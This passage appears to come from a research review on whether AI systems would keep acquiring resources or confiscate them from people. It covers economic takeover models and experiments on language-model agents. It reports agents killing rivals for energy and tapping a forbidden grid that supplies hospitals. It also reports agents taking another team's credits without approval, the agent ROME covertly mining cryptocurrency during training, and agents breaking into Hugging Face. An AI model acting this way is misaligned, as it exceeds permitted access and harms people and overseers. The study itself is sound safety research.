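These reasons for restraint depend on people producing something the AI wants. Thompson assumes people keep a *comparative advantage*. The AI may be better than people at producing zinc, but its computing power is worth more in other work, so it gains by leaving zinc to them.

That may not be enough, because people also occupy land and use energy. Suppose the AI could replace them with machines that brought in 50 units a period from the same land. Then s would be 50 instead of 10, which is more than the 40 it gets by taxing people. Taking everything would bring in more immediately and in every later period, so the AI would do it however patient it was. Thompson concludes that full confiscation requires enforcement, exit and patience to fail together. But if people are worth less to the AI than the resources they use, an AI that nobody can punish would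 confiscate everything even if it were patient and people could leave.

Olson mentions that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to hold captives, who could not produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. Thompson suggests that an AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them, and that people might pay it to stop any harm it caused as a side effect. However, it is hard to see what they could offer such an AI.

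| Model | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|
| Hanson | They play no part, since colonies produce everything themselves |
| Hendrycks | They have little to offer advanced AIs |
| Boudry and Friederich | They need not be useful to AIs, but they control which ones get copied |
| Olson | Subjects produce more than they need to live |
| Thompson | They produce something the AI wants, at a lower cost than the AI would bear |

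### One agent or many

Suppose each AI has an independent 1% chance of being one that would expand without limit. If a single AI becomes dominant and can prevent rivals from arising, its goals decide the outcome, and the chance of unlimited expansion is 1%. If a thousand independent AIs share the world, the chance that at least one is of this kind is about 99.996%. If that AI's descendants have time and room to grow and nothing stops them, they will hold most of the resources, and the typical AI's goals will matter very little.

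The other AIs could try to stop one that expands. In the example with ten expanding lineages, the 990 contented AIs hold more sites than the expanders for about 48 years. Hendrycks proposes that cooperating AIs, with human help, form a "Leviathan" to restrain any that try to seize power. This alliance would work only while no single AI was stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if its members colluded against people. In space it would also have to catch seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

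In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. If many AIs enforced a common limit on copying, they would behave like a single agent in this respect, and their shared goals would again determine how far they expanded. Conversely, a dominant AI can end up facing competition if its distant copies become rivals.

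## How present AI systems behave when they have enough

Whether a dominant AI would keep expanding depends on its goals, and nobody can determine a trained system's goals just by examining its design. Researchers can instead give present systems at least as much as they need and watch what they do. Most systems tested so far are language models, which learn from vast amounts of human text and act by writing commands. A model that takes more than it needs may have acquired a goal that more resources would serve. It may also be repeating a pattern from human writing, following a hint in the prompt (the text that sets out its situation and instructions), or responding to rivals, if any are present.

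### Keeping a number near a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, a simple goal that they could fully satisfy. Working without rivals, each model had to keep a number near a target for 100 steps. The number drifted at random, falling by about one per step on average, and the model could add any amount from an unlimited supply but couldn't subtract. Each unit it added earned one point. If the number was more than ten away from the target, the model lost ten points per step for every unit of the difference.

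Both models mostly succeeded when they had one number to manage, but with two independent numbers, both sometimes kept adding to one long after it had passed its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both numbers well for 41 steps and then began to overfill the second, which ended 227 above its target. In another, it added 15, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time to a number already almost 11,000 too high.

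An agent trying to maximise its points would have stopped, so this behaviour only looks like that of the runaway maximiser in Bostrom's examples. At step 99, the model earned 325 points for what it added and lost about 110,000 for the excess. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the model may copy its own recent actions, which it sees in the transcript at every step, or that it may fall back on maximising when it is unsure. The increases of five at a time fit the first explanation well, because a system trained to continue text will readily continue a series of numbers.

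Another of their games is also evidence against a general urge to acquire. A stock of up to 20 units regrows after each harvest, and by the game's formula a full stock can supply five units a step indefinitely. In one run, GPT-4o mini, which had taken thousands of useless units in a different game, let the stock fill up and then harvested only two, three and four units in rotation, leaving useful units behind. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, tended to harvest too much in this game.

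The models performed poorly even in a third game, where more was always better. At each step they divided ten units between two totals, each with a logarithmic reward. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the larger total at nearly every step and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. The last ten units added about 0.9 points to its reward, but would have added about 6.3 if put into the smaller total. Telling the models to balance the totals improved their performance but did not prevent such failures.

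Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each game only ten times per model, picked out the failures by hand and reported no overall failure rates. Both models were far behind the best systems of 2026. The results show that instructing a model to pursue a goal that can be fully met does not guarantee that it will stop once it has enough, but they are weak evidence that either model had its own goal of getting more.

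### A need the agent can relieve by itself

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. These agents have never read human text, so they can't have copied a habit from it. Each agent moves around a grid where it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If it reaches the goal quickly, it earns a reward close to 1. It also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time.

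The agent's *drive* is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent gains reward equal to any fall in its drive and loses reward equal to any rise. Its net reward from these changes can therefore never exceed 0.75, however often it relieves its needs.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. With this action, 2 of 80 training runs produced an agent that could do the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second environment, the figures were 0 of 20 with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

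Metoyer reports that the agents never learned the task, so their neglect of it does not show that they lost interest once they had enough. Their reward did not favour neglecting it. On each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could use the reset once or twice, finish the task and collect a discounted reward of at least 1.46, but the trained agents collected about 0.7. Their choices had stayed close to random, and when needs grew slowly they used the reset less often than chance. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored work on the task in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only three.

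Some agents without the reset pointlessly repeated rewarded actions, such as picking up the key again after dropping it. When needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 agents did this. With still faster growth, agents that did this lost more reward than they gained, because their other needs stayed near the maximum. A ceiling on the reward had made endless repetition a net loss but had not prevented it. In the second environment, the agents nearly always stopped repeating actions this way as training went on.

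These agents had no rivals and no territory to expand into, so the experiment can't show whether a satisfied agent would expand. It does show that working out which behaviour earns the most reward isn't enough to predict what a trained agent will do. This complicates plans to satisfy an AI with few resources, because an AI that can get part of its reward without working may never learn to work.

### Alone, with no task or no shortage

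Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, that they had no task and could choose what to do. Each model had three runs of ten cycles and kept its memory between cycles. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent invented a project, such as an algorithm inspired by ants. In four it experimented on its own thinking, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature.

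Gathering resources was not among these patterns, but the agents had little chance to do it. They could only store notes and message the operator, so at most they could have asked for more resources. The prompt also described them as designed for "continuous exploration", which may have steered them towards research and reflection.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language model agents in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of simple agents competing for food. An agent on a 30 × 30 grid uses two units of energy to move and one to stay put, gains 50 from each energy source it reaches, and dies if it runs out. The prompt explains these rules but sets no goal. In runs with a single agent, GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400.

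Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a lone agent taking far more than it needs. But the agent had hardly anything else to do, and its instructions about energy and death resembled the rules of a game in which a player should collect energy. Keeping a reserve was also sensible because the agent didn't know how long it had to last. The result would be more informative if the agent had also had a task it could finish with little energy.

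Masumori and Ikegami also let agents copy themselves for 150 units of energy, testing only GPT-4o mini. Energy was plentiful, and the agents could not attack or share. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps with very few deaths, although nobody had told the agents to reproduce. Most reproduced soon after they had enough energy, while some built up larger reserves first. The prompt listed reproduction among the available actions, so the agents may only have been ready to use the options they were given. That readiness could still be enough for a population to spread and for selection to begin.

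Models also differed under the same prompt. In a later simulation with two rich patches of energy and at most 60 agents, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy, while those running on GPT-4o kept roaming. Roaming uses energy and doesn't necessarily gain any, and other agents were present in both cases, so the models differed more in how much their agents moved than in how much energy they tried to acquire.

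### Scarcity and rivals

Masumori and Ikegami tested agents under extreme scarcity by placing two side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Either agent could kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The five other models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

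When the prompt also said that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the attacks without this sentence may reflect "genuine survival instincts". But a stable survival goal should withstand one added sentence, and the drop fits at least as well with a model that matches its behavior to the kind of story the prompt implies. Both readings rely on very few trials, probably six per condition, since all the percentages are multiples of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

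Agents with rivals sometimes took more even when they already had enough. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four copies of the same model in a simulation where each had to survive for 13 turns and used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a power grid for ten units at a time. According to the prompt, the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and using it was forbidden because it harmed people. In two of the three conditions, every agent started with enough power to last all 13 turns.

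Four agents need a total of only 52 units for the whole simulation. Yet even with abundant power, the most exploitative groups tapped the grid as many as 36 times, for 360 units. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Gemini model almost never tapped it under any condition. Scarcity led to substantially more tapping in nearly half of the 11 models, but it can't explain why agents with plenty of power also tapped the grid. They may have been guarding against one another, or treating the largest available number as the best move. Testing a single agent would help distinguish these explanations.

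A 2026 experiment with newer models found less aggression, but it is only a partial replication. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), five small models from the Gemma, Nemotron and Qwen families earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it on every piece of text they wrote. When the researchers added a way to sabotage a job for little energy, only one model used it, and only four times. But sabotage cancelled the reward for a job without giving the saboteur any energy, so its rarity is weak evidence about whether these models would rob one another.

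In one version of this experiment, larger models did not use up more energy for each piece of text. No agent ran out of energy in 30 rounds, and all of them gained more than they used. They still took a job in at least 97% of rounds. Hansen and colleagues had told them to maximise either their own energy or the group's, so the instructions did not set an amount that counted as enough. The choice of goal had a large effect in the main experiment, where agents could run out. Agents told to maximise their own energy never gave any away, while for one model told to maximise the group's energy, 29% of actions were donations.

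AI systems can also take too much because they plan badly. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), agents share a stock of fish for 12 simulated months. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several small open models failed to sustain the stock, typically because they caught more than 70% of the fish in the first month. The more capable GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 made it last all year. The weaker models would have caught more in the long run by waiting, so greed alone doesn't explain why they overfished.

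### Taking what nobody offered

Other experiments test for instrumental goals directly. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, presents a model with 76 written scenarios designed to draw out behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking or copying itself. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) ran it on several Qwen3 models with one of two short additions to the prompt. The first told the model to put its objective first and keep control of the resources it needed, and the second told it to be open and obey human overrides. One of the larger models proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour in 81.69% of its answers with the first addition and 2.82% with the second.

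With a swing that large, a high score on this benchmark mainly shows that the model does as the prompt suggests, and reveals little about the model's own goals. The score of the same model before it was trained to follow instructions changed less, from 60% to about 25%. The remaining 25% or so may reflect patterns learned from human text, though this version may also just be worse at following instructions. In every case the models only wrote answers and had no real resources to take.

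*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten recent models on ordinary office tasks with working tools and no rival agents. In one task, a cloud service is about to exceed its budget. The agent can scale the service down or ask for an extension, but it can also take credits from another team without the required approval. Across 1,680 runs of seven such tasks, agents took a shortcut like this 86 times (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

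The researchers also varied how useful the shortcut was. With the official route open and the shortcut forbidden, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210. The reported differences imply that when the rules allowed the shortcut, agents used it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped and in only one if it was useless. Agents that wanted resources for their own sake would not have almost stopped taking them when they were no longer useful. The agents also took modest amounts. In one run where scaling down still left the budget 500 credits short, the model GLM-5.1 took exactly 500 from the other team. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

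On a small scale, this supports both Omohundro's reasoning about means and ends and the view that an agent will stop once it has what the task requires. But the tasks were short, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that behaviour doesn't reveal a model's underlying goals. The prompt also mattered here. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, where the official route was blocked, a reminder of the policy reduced the shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

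A more striking case occurred outside such tests. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent called ROME, describes how the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and diverted some of the training processors to mining cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for this, and the tasks didn't require it. When a firewall at Alibaba Cloud detected suspicious traffic from the training servers, the developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. They traced the commands to the agent by comparing the times of the alerts with their logs.

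ROME's mining was real acquisition, and the report mentions no rival that could have prompted it. The developers call the events "instrumental side effects" of training the agent to use tools. But mining is instrumental only if the money or computing power helps the agent do something else, and the developers say its tasks did not require mining. ROME had also learned from about a million software repositories, which may well have included mining programs, so it could have been reproducing something it had seen. The developers matched alerts to logged commands, which establishes what the agent did but doesn't explain why it did it.

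Motives are somewhat clearer in another incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how their evaluation was scored.
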